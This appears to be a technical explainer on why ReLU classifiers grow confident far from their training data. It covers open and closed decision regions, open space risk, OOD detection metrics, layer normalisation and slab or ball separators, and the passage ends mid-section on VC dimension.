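# Why neural classifiers are confident far from their training data, and how closed decision regions help them reject unfamiliar inputs

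## What it means to accept or reject an unfamiliar input

A classifier is a program that assigns each input one label from a fixed list, such as a digit for a scanned character, a species for a photograph, or "attack" or "normal" for a burst of network traffic. A neural classifier learns to do this from labelled examples, by adjusting the weights that connect a network of simple units. Most such systems rely on the assumption that the inputs they receive in use come from the same distribution as their training examples. Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021) call this the closed-set assumption in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*. In practice, a classifier can receive any kind of input. A digit classifier given a letter, a smudge or pure noise still returns a digit, unless somebody has built in a way to answer "none of these".

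The classifier may also assign a high probability to the digit it chooses. In an early demonstration, Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random Gaussian noise to a small network trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits (*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, 2016). The network gave its chosen digit an average probability of 91%.

### A classifier with one straight boundary

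An example with two measurements per input, x₁ and x₂, shows how this happens. Each input is a point in the plane. Suppose the training points of class A cluster around (1, 1) and those of class B around (3, 3), with the line x₁ + x₂ = 4 midway between them. This line is a hyperplane, a set of points where a weighted sum of the coordinates equals a constant. A hyperplane divides the space into two halfspaces.

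A network can produce this boundary with two rectified linear units (ReLUs). A ReLU takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. One unit outputs z_A = max(0, 4 − x₁ − x₂) and the other outputs z_B = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 4). Each is zero on one side of the boundary and rises steadily with distance from it on the other. These outputs are the logits, the network's raw scores for the classes. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, so the probability of B is e^(z_B) / (e^(z_A) + e^(z_B)). Confidence is the largest class probability.

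At (3, 3), in the middle of class B, the logits are 0 and 2 and the confidence is about 0.88. At (1003, 3), a thousand units to the right and far from all the training data, the logit for B is 1002. The classifier still answers B, with a confidence about 10^(−435) below 1, which a computer rounds to 1. The point (1003, −998) is also more than a thousand units from the data, but it lies close to the boundary line, so the classifier answers B with a confidence of only 0.73. Confidence therefore rises along most straight paths away from the data, but not all of them, and the classifier assigns a label at every point.

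### Why some region must run to infinity

The set of inputs to which a classifier gives one particular label is the decision region of that label. Beise, Dias Da Cruz and Schröder (2018), in *On decision regions of narrow deep neural networks*, define it as the set of points where the output for that class exceeds every other output. In the example both decision regions are halfspaces. A region is open if it extends without limit in at least one direction, and closed if it is bounded on every side, so that some ball, however large, contains it. (Topologists use both words in another sense.)

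Replacing the ReLUs with other units cannot close both regions. The same limit applies to any classifier with finitely many labels and a rule for breaking ties, so that every input gets exactly one label. If all of its decision regions were closed, each would fit inside some ball around the origin, and the largest of these balls would contain them all. A point outside that ball would then have no label, which contradicts the assumption. At least one region is therefore open, regardless of the network's units, number of layers, or training.

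Using different units can only move the problem from one class to another. Suppose the classifier answers B within a distance of 2 from (3, 3) and A everywhere else. Class B now has a closed region, but the classifier now confidently assigns the point (1003, 3) to A.

The type of unit and the width of the network affect how many of the regions are open. Beise and colleagues proved that if no layer is wider than the number of input coordinates, and the activation is a ReLU or any continuous, strictly monotonic function, then every connected piece of every decision region is unbounded. Such a network cannot even roughly approximate a function that equals −1 at the centre of a cube and +1 on its surface, because that would require a bounded region of negative values. The theorem does not cover wider networks, but the covering argument above still applies to them.

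Pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, so every image lies in a box and no decision region can extend to infinity. But the classifier still assigns a label to every point in the box, and most of the box's volume consists of images that look like static.

### Rejection and background classes

If every known class has a closed region, the system needs either a reject option or a background class to cover the rest of the input space. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for this task, defines the reject option with a threshold λ and a score S(x) that is high for unfamiliar inputs. The system rejects x when S(x) ≥ λ and otherwise passes it to the classifier. The inputs it does not reject make up its acceptance region. A background class is an extra label for inputs of no interest, and its region can be unbounded.

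Either device can produce closed regions, but neither guarantees them. Suppose the example classifier rejects every input on which its confidence is below 0.8. Confidence equals 0.8 where the logits differ by ln 4, about 1.39, so the rejected inputs form a band along the boundary line and the accepted ones still form two halfspaces, one of which contains the point (1003, 3). A background class with a constant logit of 1 also rejects only a band in the middle, because it is chosen only where the other two logits are both below 1. In this example, both devices reject inputs that fall between A and B but accept inputs that resemble neither.

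Boult and colleagues write in *Learning and the Unknown* (2019) that "uncertain is not unknown". They add that an unknown input need not look uncertain to the system, and conclude that neither a rule for rejecting uncertain inputs nor a background class is sufficient by itself. Success depends on the shape of the resulting acceptance region.

### Which inputs ought to be rejected

An out-of-distribution (OOD) input does not come from the distribution that produced the training data. Zhang and colleagues found no formal definition in earlier work and proposed that a distribution is OOD relative to a reference distribution if some regions hold almost all of its probability but a vanishingly small amount of the reference's. The probability is over inputs and labels together, and for image classifiers the label mostly determines whether an input is OOD. A photograph of an apple is OOD for a classifier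 trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes such as airplane, bird and truck. If a classifier has dogs among its classes, a photograph of a dog remains in distribution even when it is blurry.

Far OOD inputs are clearly unlike the training data, while near OOD inputs resemble it but belong to none of its classes. For CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues count photographs of other kinds of object as near, and handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes as far. ImageNet's thousand classes cover so much that sorting by meaning becomes ambiguous, so they grouped its test sets by how well existing detectors performed on them. "Near" and "far" therefore partly describe how hard inputs are to detect, and should not be read as distances in the input space. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) gives the example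 of a dog whose coat resembles a particular cat's. Pixel by pixel, the two can be more alike than two breeds of cat, so a tight boundary around the cats in pixel space could easily include that dog.

When only one class is of interest, called the normal class, an input outside it is usually called an anomaly. Ruff and colleagues suppose that normal data follow a probability density p, and call a point x anomalous if p(x) ≤ τ for some threshold τ. If the normal class is cats, some writers call a dog an anomaly, a cat of a rare breed an outlier and a cat of a new breed a novelty. Ruff and colleagues drop the distinction because essentially the same methods detect all three. The research fields overlap too. Salehi and colleagues describe open-set recognition as training a system on K of the N classes that will appear later and having it detect inputs from the rest; one-class classification is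 the case K = 1.

### How much space a class should claim

The covering argument gives a yes-or-no verdict on each region. Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues (2013), in *Toward Open Set Recognition*, wanted a quantity that a training procedure could reduce. Their starting point was the support vector machine, a classifier that places a hyperplane so as to leave the widest possible margin between two classes. If one of the classes is "dog", a whole halfspace becomes dog, and a raccoon, absent from the training data, may well land in it. They called the space far from any known example open space, and defined open space risk as a ratio of volumes within some large ball:

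open space risk = (volume of open space that gets the class's label) / (total volume that gets the class's label).

We can define what counts as far by drawing a ball around the training data and a larger ball with the same centre, then treating the shell between them as open space. In the two-class example, let the inner disc have radius 4 and centre (2, 2). The table gives the risk for three regions that might carry the label B. One of them is a slab, the region between two parallel hyperplanes. An equality separator selects a slab because it labels inputs by how close they are to a hyperplane.

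| Region with label B | Risk, outer radius 40 | Risk, outer radius 400 | Share of outer disc's area, radius 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halfspace x₁ + x₂ > 4 | 0.99 | 0.9999 | 50% |
| Slab 2 units wide, parallel to the boundary and centred on (3, 3) | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.3% |
| Disc of radius 2 around (3, 3) | 0 | 0 | 0.0025% |

For a halfspace whose boundary passes through the common centre, the risk is 1 − (r/R)^d, where r and R are the inner and outer radii and d is the number of input coordinates. The risk rises quickly with d. With 100 coordinates, it exceeds 0.999 even when the outer radius is only 10% larger than the inner one.

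A slab extends to infinity, so its risk approaches 1 under Scheirer and colleagues' own ratio, which compares labelled open space with all labelled space. They put the risk at zero in the limit because they compare the slab with the whole ball instead, and its share of a growing ball shrinks to zero, as the last column of the table illustrates. The slab does improve on a halfspace, since it covers far less space, but only the disc is closed.

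A classifier that accepted almost nothing would have very low open space risk, so Scheirer and colleagues minimise the sum of open space risk and a weighted measure of error on the training data. Zhang and colleagues define open space risk with probabilities instead of volumes, as the chance of accepting an OOD input divided by the sum of that chance and the chance of accepting a familiar one. A detector that accepts 40% of OOD inputs and 95% of familiar ones then has a risk of 0.40/1.35, or about 0.30. One can estimate this version from test data, but the result depends on which OOD data the tester chose.

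A statistical ideal for the accepted region is the density level set at level α, the smallest region that holds at least a share 1 − α of the normal data. It consists of the points where the density exceeds a threshold τ, which depends on α (Lau, Seck and colleagues, 2023, *Revisiting Non-separable Binary Classification and its Applications in Anomaly Detection*). For a standard bell curve and α = 0.05, it is the interval from −1.96 to 1.96, which has length 3.92. The half-line of all values below 1.645 also holds 95% of the data, but it is infinitely long. In the plane, if class B follows a circular Gaussian around (3, 3) with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each direction, the 95% level set is a disc with a radius of about 1.22.

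A level set with threshold τ > 0 has volume at most 1/τ, because the total probability cannot exceed 1. Ruff and colleagues make the further assumption that the normal data occupy a small, bounded region, which they call the concentration assumption and regard as fundamental to anomaly detection. The density can still be positive everywhere, as a bell curve's is. In applications p is unknown, so any method has to estimate the level set from a sample, and even a perfect estimate at α = 0.05 rejects one normal input in twenty.

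Writers on AI safety have posed the same problem informally, using burritos. Given a few examples of burritos, the task is to find a rule that accepts all of them and rejects every known non-burrito. The rule should cover as little area as possible while still accepting a burrito slightly different from the examples.

### Three measures of a detector

Volumes are hard to compute for a trained network, so researchers mostly judge detectors by counting how many test inputs they reject. They run the detector on a set of familiar inputs and a set of OOD inputs and compare the scores. Papers differ on which set they call "positive". If OOD inputs are positive, the true positive rate (TPR) is the share of OOD inputs that the system rejects, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of familiar inputs that it rejects.

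AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots TPR against FPR at every possible threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen OOD input gets a higher unfamiliarity score than a randomly chosen familiar one. If three familiar inputs score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 and two OOD inputs score 0.3 and 0.8, the OOD input scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 83%. A useless detector gets 50% and a perfect one 100%. Hendrycks and Gimpel point out that switching the positive class doesn't change the AUROC if the sign of the score is also reversed. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, which is why confidence in their noise experiment could separate noise from digits with an AUROC of 90% even though average confidence on the noise was 91%. Confidence on the digits was mostly higher still.

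AUPR is the area under the curve of precision against recall. Precision is the share of inputs flagged as positive that are actually positive, and recall is another name for TPR. AUPR depends on which class is treated as positive and on the mix of the test set, so it is hard to interpret without knowing the positive class and the baseline score from random guessing. When Hendrycks and Gimpel tested a CIFAR-10 classifier on a mixture of scenes and noise, the same detector had an AUPR of 88% with familiar inputs as positives and 98% with OOD inputs as positives. Random guessing would have given 24% and 76%.

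The false positive rate at 95% true positive rate (FPR95) is measured at a single strict threshold, and its meaning depends on which inputs count as positive. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, and Zhang and colleagues treat OOD inputs as positive, so their FPR95 is the share of familiar inputs wrongly flagged as OOD when the threshold detects 95% of OOD inputs. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) and *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) treat familiar inputs as positive, so their FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs wrongly accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of familiar inputs.

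Suppose a detector is tested on 1,000 familiar inputs and 100 OOD inputs. At the threshold that rejects 95 of the OOD inputs, it also rejects 300 familiar ones, so its FPR95 is 30% with OOD as positive. At the looser threshold that accepts 950 familiar inputs, it also accepts 40 OOD ones, so the same detector's FPR95 is 40% with familiar as positive. A user can find the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar inputs using familiar data alone, but needs a sample of OOD inputs to find the one that rejects 95% of those.

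## Testing whether confidence rises away from the training data

In the two-class example, confidence rose along most straight paths away from the data. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that ReLU networks in general behave this way, under one mild condition. The result covers fully connected, convolutional and residual layers, average and max pooling, and the leaky ReLU, which has a small slope where the ordinary ReLU outputs zero. The proof has three steps, and its construction can also be used to test a trained classifier.

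### Why confidence tends to 1 along a ray

Once we fix which ReLUs are on and which are off (outputting zero), the network only multiplies by constants and adds constants. The logits are then an affine function of the input, f(x) = Vx + c, where V has one row per class and c is a constant vector. With N hidden units there are at most 2^N on–off patterns, so there are finitely many such functions. For a given pattern, each unit restricts the inputs to one side of a hyperplane. The inputs that share the pattern therefore form an intersection of N halfspaces, which is a convex polytope and contains the whole segment between any two of its points.

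The example network has two hidden units, so it has four possible patterns, but only two occur on regions with any area. Where x₁ + x₂ < 4, the logits are 4 − x₁ − x₂ for A and 0 for B, so the rows of V are (−1, −1) and (0, 0). Where x₁ + x₂ > 4, the rows are (0, 0) and (1, 1).

The second step follows a ray, the set of points ax for a fixed input x and a growing scale factor a > 0. Each polytope is convex, so it contains the whole segment between any two of its points, and a ray that leaves it cannot return. Since there are finitely many polytopes, the ray eventually enters one that it never leaves.

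In that last polytope V and c no longer change. Writing v_k for the row of class k, the gap between the logits of classes k and l is

z_k(ax) − z_l(ax) = a(v_k − v_l)·x + (c_k − c_l).

This is a straight line in a. Let k be the class with the largest v_k·x. If no other class ties with it, every gap between k and another class has a positive slope and grows without limit. The probability of k is

1 / (1 + Σ e^(−gap)),

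where the sum runs over the other classes. Every term in the sum shrinks to zero, so the probability tends to 1.

A tie needs (v_k − v_l)·x = 0 for two different rows, which restricts x to a hyperplane. Finitely many hyperplanes have no volume, so the theorem holds for almost every x. In the example, the ray through (1, −1) is an exception because it runs parallel to the boundary. Along it, x₁ + x₂ stays at 0 and the confidence in A stays at 0.98 at any distance. The point (1003, −998) is not an exception, even though its confidence was only 0.73. Doubling both coordinates raises the gap from 1 to 6 and the confidence to 0.998.

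The same argument works for a ray that starts at any point, such as a training example, and goes in any direction, again with exceptions of zero volume.

### The condition on identical rows

The theorem assumes that V has no two identical rows in any polytope. If the two leading classes had identical rows, the gap between their logits would be constant and neither probability could tend to 1. A very small network can violate this assumption. Removing the unit for class A from the example leaves the logits 0 and max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 4). Where x₁ + x₂ < 4, both rows are zero, the logits are equal, and the confidence is 0.5 however far the input is from the data.

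Hein and colleagues consider the condition very weak because they can hardly imagine a normally trained network violating it unless its output is constant anyway. If a region does violate it, the theorem fails only for rays that end in that region. The condition is also stricter than necessary, since the proof still holds when losing classes have identical rows, and bounded polytopes don't affect it. Enforcing identical rows during training would be a way to prevent the fault, but they leave open how to do this.

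The theorem of Hein and colleagues holds for any weights, whether or not training produced them. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proved in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* that very wide ReLU networks trained by gradient descent converge to linear functions along any direction from the origin. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) warns against confusing the two results, because the first concerns what an architecture can represent and the second concerns what gradient descent converges to. The first is more discouraging for someone building a classifier, because a different training procedure can change which class wins along a ray and how soon, but it cannot stop confidence from rising while the rows differ.

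A confidence threshold therefore fails to reject most inputs far from the data. If a system accepts every input whose confidence exceeds some threshold below 1, almost every ray eventually enters the acceptance region and stays there, so the region is open. As a ball around the data grows, the accepted share of its volume approaches 100%.

### Why a temperature does not help

One common adjustment divides all the logits by a constant T, called the temperature, before the softmax. A T above 1 makes the probabilities more even. For example, two classes might have a logit gap of 0.5a − 2 along some ray.

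| Scale factor a | Logit gap | Confidence, T = 1 | Confidence, T = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 0.953 | 0.574 |
| 20 | 8 | 0.9997 | 0.690 |
| 100 | 48 | 1 (to 20 decimal places) | 0.992 |
| 142 | 69 | 1 (to 29 decimal places) | 0.999 |

Confidence reaches 99.9% when the gap equals T × ln 999, or about 6.9T. That happens at a ≈ 18 without a temperature and at a ≈ 142 with T = 10. A higher temperature moves this point outwards roughly in proportion, but confidence still approaches 1 for any finite T.

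Delaying the rise in confidence with a temperature doesn't improve rejection in this example, because the temperature also lowers confidence on familiar inputs, so the threshold has to come down too. With two classes, a larger gap always means higher confidence, so a system that must accept a familiar input with a gap of 5 also accepts every point on the ray beyond a = 14, at any temperature. With more classes, a temperature can change the order in which confidence ranks the inputs, which is why Liang and colleagues use one in a detector. But confidence still tends to 1 as inputs move farther away. Hein and colleagues draw the same conclusion about reject options that depend only on the classifier's output.

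### Scaling inputs until the classifier is certain

The theorem guarantees that a suitable scale factor exists, but doesn't give its size. The result would matter to few users if confidence reached 99.9% only at a million times the normal range of the inputs. Hein and colleagues measured the factor by scaling up inputs, as in the proof. For an image x of uniform random noise, with every pixel value between 0 and 1, they searched for the smallest scale factor a ≥ 1 at which the classifier's confidence on ax reached 99.9%. They repeated this 10,000 times and reported the median a.

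The MNIST classifier was a small convolutional network. The classifiers for SVHN (photographed house numbers), CIFAR-10, and CIFAR-100 (small photographs in a hundred classes) were residual networks. All were trained in the ordinary way with weight decay, a penalty on large weights that is known to reduce overconfidence.

Most scaled images have pixel values above 1, so they are no longer valid images. Hein and colleagues therefore projected each one back into the permitted range and counted how many still had a confidence above 95%. They also measured confidence on unscaled noise, which was smoother than the noise in the scaling test because they had blurred it and then stretched its contrast. Finally, they adjusted such noise images in 200 small steps to raise confidence, changing no pixel value by more than 0.3.

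| Training data | Mean confidence, test images | Mean confidence, smoothed noise | Mean confidence, optimised noise | Median scale factor for 99.9% | Still above 95% after projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.991 | 0.463 | 1.000 | 1.5 | 98.7% |
| SVHN | 0.980 | 0.720 | 1.000 | 28.1 | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.949 | 0.825 | 1.000 | 8.1 | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.751 | 0.614 | 1.000 | 9.9 | 99.8% |

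The medians describe particular networks from 2018 and are mainly of historical interest. Half of the MNIST noise images needed a scale factor of 1.5 or less, so "far away" need not mean very far, at least for MNIST. The ordering of the datasets is harder to interpret, because SVHN had the largest median factor, yet its classifier was more confident than the MNIST classifier on smoothed noise. The scale factor and the confidence on ordinary noise therefore measure different things.

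Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, ran a later version of the test with a fixed factor. They created far-away inputs in two ways, by multiplying a noise image by 10,000 and by moving 10,000 units from a noise image in a random direction. They set the threshold so that each classifier accepted 95% of familiar inputs. Across five image datasets, the normally trained networks accepted at least 99.4% of the far-away inputs in both cases. The high confidence therefore does not depend on moving directly away from the origin.

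Anyone repeating the test should attend to a few details:

- Confidence can dip and recover near the data, where the ray still crosses from one polytope to another. A search that assumes a steady rise may miss the smallest factor, so it is safer to try a fine grid of factors.
- The origin depends on the preprocessing. If the system subtracts an average image first, the zero input is that average image and not a black one.
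- In single-precision arithmetic, confidence rounds to exactly 1 once the gap passes about 17. The logit gap is more informative at large scales, and it should settle into a straight line.
- For a ReLU network the theorem already predicts that the search will succeed. The useful results are the size of the factor and the share of inputs that the system's actual threshold would accept.

Training that lowers confidence on noise can increase the factor by which an input must be scaled before the network becomes highly confident, but Hein and colleagues still found a finite factor for every ReLU network they tested. They also proved that an RBF network's predictions become almost uniform across classes far from the data.

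### Inputs with a limited range

Pixel values are bounded, so an image cannot be moved along a ray indefinitely, and the theorem does not strictly apply to images, as Hein and colleagues acknowledge. Overconfidence inside the image range has to be tested by experiment, and the last column of the table gives the relevant evidence. Projection reduces every value above 1 to 1. At the CIFAR-10 median of 8.1, about 88% of the values in a noise image end up at the maximum, so the projected images are mostly white with scattered darker or coloured dots. These are valid images that contain no object, yet the classifier was more than 95% confident on nearly all of them.

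A search had already selected these images for high confidence before the projection, so they do not represent images in general. The smoothed noise, which was not selected this way, gave more moderate results. On CIFAR-10, confidence separated smoothed noise from test images with an AUROC of 83%. After the noise was optimised to raise confidence, the AUROC fell to 3.5%, far worse than guessing. The optimised noise nearly always received higher confidence than the real photographs, so a test on random noise alone would have missed most of the fault.

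Other kinds of data lack a natural limit. A laboratory value in a patient's record can be a thousand times too large because somebody entered the wrong unit, and elapsed time can grow without bound. *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression* (2026) applies the theorem to models that predict a patient's disease score from a brain scan, which is bounded, and a time, which is not. In its experiments on synthetic and real data, predictions already reached their limiting distribution at practical time horizons, such as a few years beyond the observations given to the model.

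### What layer normalisation changes

Many current networks, including most language models, contain a step that breaks the proof. Layer normalisation takes the n outputs of a layer for a single input, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. Division by a quantity that depends on the input is not an affine operation, so the network no longer consists of affine pieces. If the normalisation comes just before the final linear layer, the vector that reaches that layer has length √n whatever the input. The logit gap between classes k and l then cannot exceed

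√n × ‖w_k − w_l‖ + |b_k − b_l|,

where w and b are the final layer's weights and constants. Rashid and colleagues note that confidence can tend to 1 only if a logit gap tends to infinity, and conclude that networks with layer normalisation escape the problem. Batch normalisation offers no such protection. In use it divides by fixed numbers stored during training, which is an affine operation, so a far-away input can still produce unlimited logits.

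Even when confidence has an upper limit, that limit can be close to 1. With 64 units, weight vectors that differ by a length of 1 and equal constants, the largest possible gap is 8, which allows a confidence of 0.9997. Layer normalisation can also remove information about distance. Applied to the two outputs of the running example, it changes 0 and 2 at (3, 3) to −1 and 1, and does the same to 0 and 1002 at (1003, 3). Both points get a confidence of 0.88, as does every other point off the boundary line, so confidence no longer depends on distance. If the final layer multiplied the normalised outputs by 4, all these points would have a confidence of 0.9997.

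Bounded activations such as tanh also limit the logits, but a theorem by Beise and colleagues shows that narrow networks with such activations still have only open decision regions. Open regions and confidence that tends to 1 are therefore separate faults, and the scaling test detects only the second. A network might never reach 99.9% confidence and still accept every far-away input at the threshold in use.

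In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) prove that a single layer normalisation anywhere in an infinitely wide, fully connected network trained to convergence on a squared error keeps the expected output bounded over the whole input space. Without it, some training sets lead to unbounded outputs. The bound grows in proportion to the number of training examples, and they acknowledge that it may be loose. The result also depends on how gradient descent chooses the weights, because other weights that minimise the training loss can produce arbitrarily large outputs even with layer normalisation. The output is still bounded for any given weights, but that bound grows with the weights.

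Ziomek and colleagues tested networks that predict numbers, so their experiments bear on confidence only indirectly. In one experiment, networks learned to predict a structural property of proteins from examples with a surface area below 20,000 square ångströms and were then tested on larger proteins. On these, the share of variance explained (R²) was 0.50 with layer normalisation and 0.31 without it, compared with about 0.60 and about 0.58 on proteins of familiar size. Ziomek and colleagues do not claim that normalisation solves extrapolation, since a bounded prediction can still be wrong.

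Some evidence on classification comes from language models, which choose the next word from a fixed vocabulary. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* removed the normalisation from GPT-2 Medium, an older OpenAI model, and retrained it to compensate. The average entropy of the model's predictions, which measures how evenly it spreads probability over the vocabulary, fell from 2.86 to 2.53.

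The 2025 paper reports the same overconfidence in its other models without normalisation. Normalisation therefore seems to limit confidence in practice, although this comparison included no inputs far from the training data.

### Why confidence often falls on shifted images

Several experiments seem to contradict the theorem. In Hendrycks and Gimpel's, for example, confidence was mostly lower on noise than on digits. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu, 2021) reports an AUROC of 84% from softmax confidence even on a dataset where the classifier's confidence was justifiably low on much of the training data.

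Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, proposed a general pattern behind such results. They argue that as inputs become less like the training data, predictions drift towards the one that would minimise average training loss if the model had to give the same prediction for every input. For a classifier, that prediction gives each class a probability equal to its frequency in the training data. With ten equally common classes, each gets 10%, so the drift lowers confidence.

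The experiments tested the idea on eight datasets of images and text, using convolutional networks and a transformer. The shifts included rotated digits, noisy photographs, sketches of familiar objects and product reviews by new customers. A separate small model, trained to tell the shifted inputs from the training inputs, measured the size of each shift. The more easily it could tell them apart, the closer the classifier's predictions tended to be to the constant answer.

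The proposed explanation is that shifted inputs produce a weaker signal inside the network. Training aligns each layer's weights with the few directions in which the features of training inputs vary. The features of a shifted input point partly in other directions, so the weights respond to them less strongly and the signal shrinks from layer to layer. The constants added at each layer then dominate the output. In the trained networks, these constants alone produced something close to the best single answer for all inputs. The signal shrank in networks with batch normalisation, with layer normalisation and with neither.

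This fits with the theorem because the two results concern different changes to the input. Kang and colleagues change its content while keeping its size within the normal range, and their mathematical analysis assumes inputs of length at most 1. Hein and colleagues keep the content and increase the size. Suppose a network without added constants has a logit gap of 10 on a training image and 0.5 on an equally large shifted image, where its confidence is 0.62. Multiplying the shifted image by 20 also multiplies its gap by 20, which raises the gap to 10 and the confidence to 0.99995. The weak alignment slows the rise, but the gap still grows without limit as the input gets larger.

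Ziomek and colleagues suggest another reason for the drift. In a very wide ReLU network, a function that measures the similarity between inputs determines the trained network's predictions. When the inputs have many dimensions, this function is almost constant until the inputs become large, so much of the space outside the training data may receive nearly the same prediction.

It is less clear how far a builder can rely on the drift. Most of the tests used familiar classes in an unfamiliar style, such as a rotated 6, and Zhang and colleagues would count many of these as in distribution. For the product reviews, Kang and colleagues kept only the shifted examples that the classifier got wrong, which probably favours low confidence. They also report exceptions. When they deliberately altered MNIST digits to mislead the classifier, the internal signal grew and the predictions moved away from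 the constant answer. A network that predicted age from photographs of faces drifted as expected when they blurred the images, but when they added speckled noise it instead predicted higher ages, perhaps because the uneven texture resembled wrinkles.

The drift toward a constant answer can be useful if that answer is cautious. Kang and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 to predict the reward for each possible action. The reward was +1 for naming the right class, −4 for naming a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. Always naming the same class gives an average reward of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5, so the best constant prediction favours abstaining. This network abstained more often as the shift increased. A standard classifier never abstained, because its training did not reward abstaining.

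### Other measures of uncertainty

If one network's confidence is unreliable, a builder might train several and check whether they agree. This set of networks is an ensemble. Monte Carlo dropout imitates one cheaply by running a single network many times with randomly chosen units switched off. Ulmer and Cinà (2020), in *Know Your Limits*, examined four scores that such methods use:

- the largest class probability;
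- the variance of each class's probability across the networks, averaged over classes;
- the entropy of the averaged probabilities;
- the mutual information, which is that entropy minus the average entropy of the individual networks, and is meant to isolate disagreement.

They increased one input feature without limit and kept the others fixed. They proved that all four scores settle at fixed values for ReLU networks if the matrix V has no zero entries in the final polytope of any of the networks, so that every logit keeps changing with the feature. This condition fails, for example, where a decision boundary runs parallel to the feature's axis. In one of their plots, for a simple problem with two interlocking crescents of points, V had a zero entry at about 6.3% of the plotted points.

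An uncertainty score that stops changing far from the training data can settle at a high or low value. Suppose five networks each become certain as an input moves far from the data in some direction, with three choosing class A and two choosing class B. Their averaged probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, which gives an entropy of 0.67 (in natural units). Since each network's own entropy is zero, the mutual information is also 0.67, and a detector could reject the input. If all five choose A, both scores are zero, as they are in the middle of class A's training data, so no threshold on either score can separate the distant input from familiar ones.

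How useful an ensemble is far from the data therefore depends on how often its members disagree there. If five members each chose between two classes independently and at random, they would all agree in only 1 in 16 directions. But members trained on the same data are not independent, and Ulmer and Cinà's plots for an ordinary ensemble show large open regions of constant uncertainty. These regions were less apparent for an ensemble whose training encouraged its members to differ. Ulmer and Cinà left open whether their theorem extends to the GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU common in language models, and their argument does not cover features that take only a few distinct values.

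In *Trust Issues*, Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020) tested a wide range of uncertainty methods on medical records, which contain both numerical and categorical features. They used groups of patients that a hospital might encounter but that were absent from the training data. Almost none of the methods identified these patients convincingly.

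## Choosing units that can close a region: halfspaces, slabs and balls

Confidence rises far from the training data because each ReLU's output grows without limit on one side of a hyperplane. To create a closed acceptance region, a designer can surround the data with enough of these units or use units of another shape. The main options are halfspaces, slabs and balls, which differ in how many are needed to enclose a region.

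### Three rules for a single unit

A halfspace separator accepts an input x if w·x + b ≥ 0, where w is a vector of weights and b is a constant. Lau and colleagues' strict equality separator uses the same weighted sum but accepts x if w·x + b = 0, so the accepted points are exactly those on the hyperplane. It can instead accept every point off the hyperplane. The freedom to choose between these two versions is called label flipping.

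A hyperplane has no volume, so a noisy measurement almost never lands exactly on one. The tolerant version, which Lau and colleagues call an ε-error separator, therefore accepts x if |w·x + b| ≤ ε for some ε > 0. This region is a slab of width 2ε/‖w‖, so larger weights make it thinner. As before, the labels can be flipped, in which case the separator accepts everything outside the slab.

An RBF separator accepts x if it lies within a distance r of a centre c, which gives a ball.

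Gradient descent needs smooth functions, so a network replaces the slab with a bump activation such as exp(−z²/2σ²), where z = w·x + b. The inputs where the bump is at least half its full height still form a slab, |z| ≤ 1.18σ. Flake's hyper-ridge units of the 1990s and the one-vs-set machine of Scheirer and colleagues used the same slab, without label flipping, before the name "equality separator" existed.

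### XOR and the far end of the line

Textbooks often use the exclusive-or function, XOR, to explain why networks need hidden layers. XOR takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and is true when exactly one of them is 1, so it is true at (0, 1) and (1, 0) and false at (0, 0) and (1, 1).

No halfspace can accept (0, 1) and (1, 0) while rejecting (0, 0) and (1, 1). Accepting the first two points requires w₂ + b ≥ 0 and w₁ + b ≥ 0, which add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≥ 0. Rejecting the other two requires b < 0 and w₁ + w₂ + b < 0, which add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2b < 0, contradicting the first sum.

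A strict equality separator needs only the line x₁ + x₂ = 1 to solve XOR. Both true points lie on the line, while the false points have sums of 0 and 2. Lau and colleagues conclude that a linear model can learn XOR. Whether the model is linear depends on the definition, because the score x₁ + x₂ − 1 is linear but the test accepts only a score of zero and rejects scores on both sides.

The points (100, −99) and (1,000,000, −999,999) also lie on the line. The separator classifies all four training points correctly but still accepts inputs arbitrarily far from them. The tolerant version accepts these distant inputs too, for any ε. A single slab in the plane is therefore an open region.

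### What label flipping adds

The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension measures how flexible a family of rules is. It is the largest number m such that the family can label some set of m points in all 2^m possible ways. Halfspaces in n dimensions have a VC dimension of n + 1. In the plane that is 3, because halfspaces can produce all eight labellings of a triangle's corners but miss at least one labelling of every set of four points.

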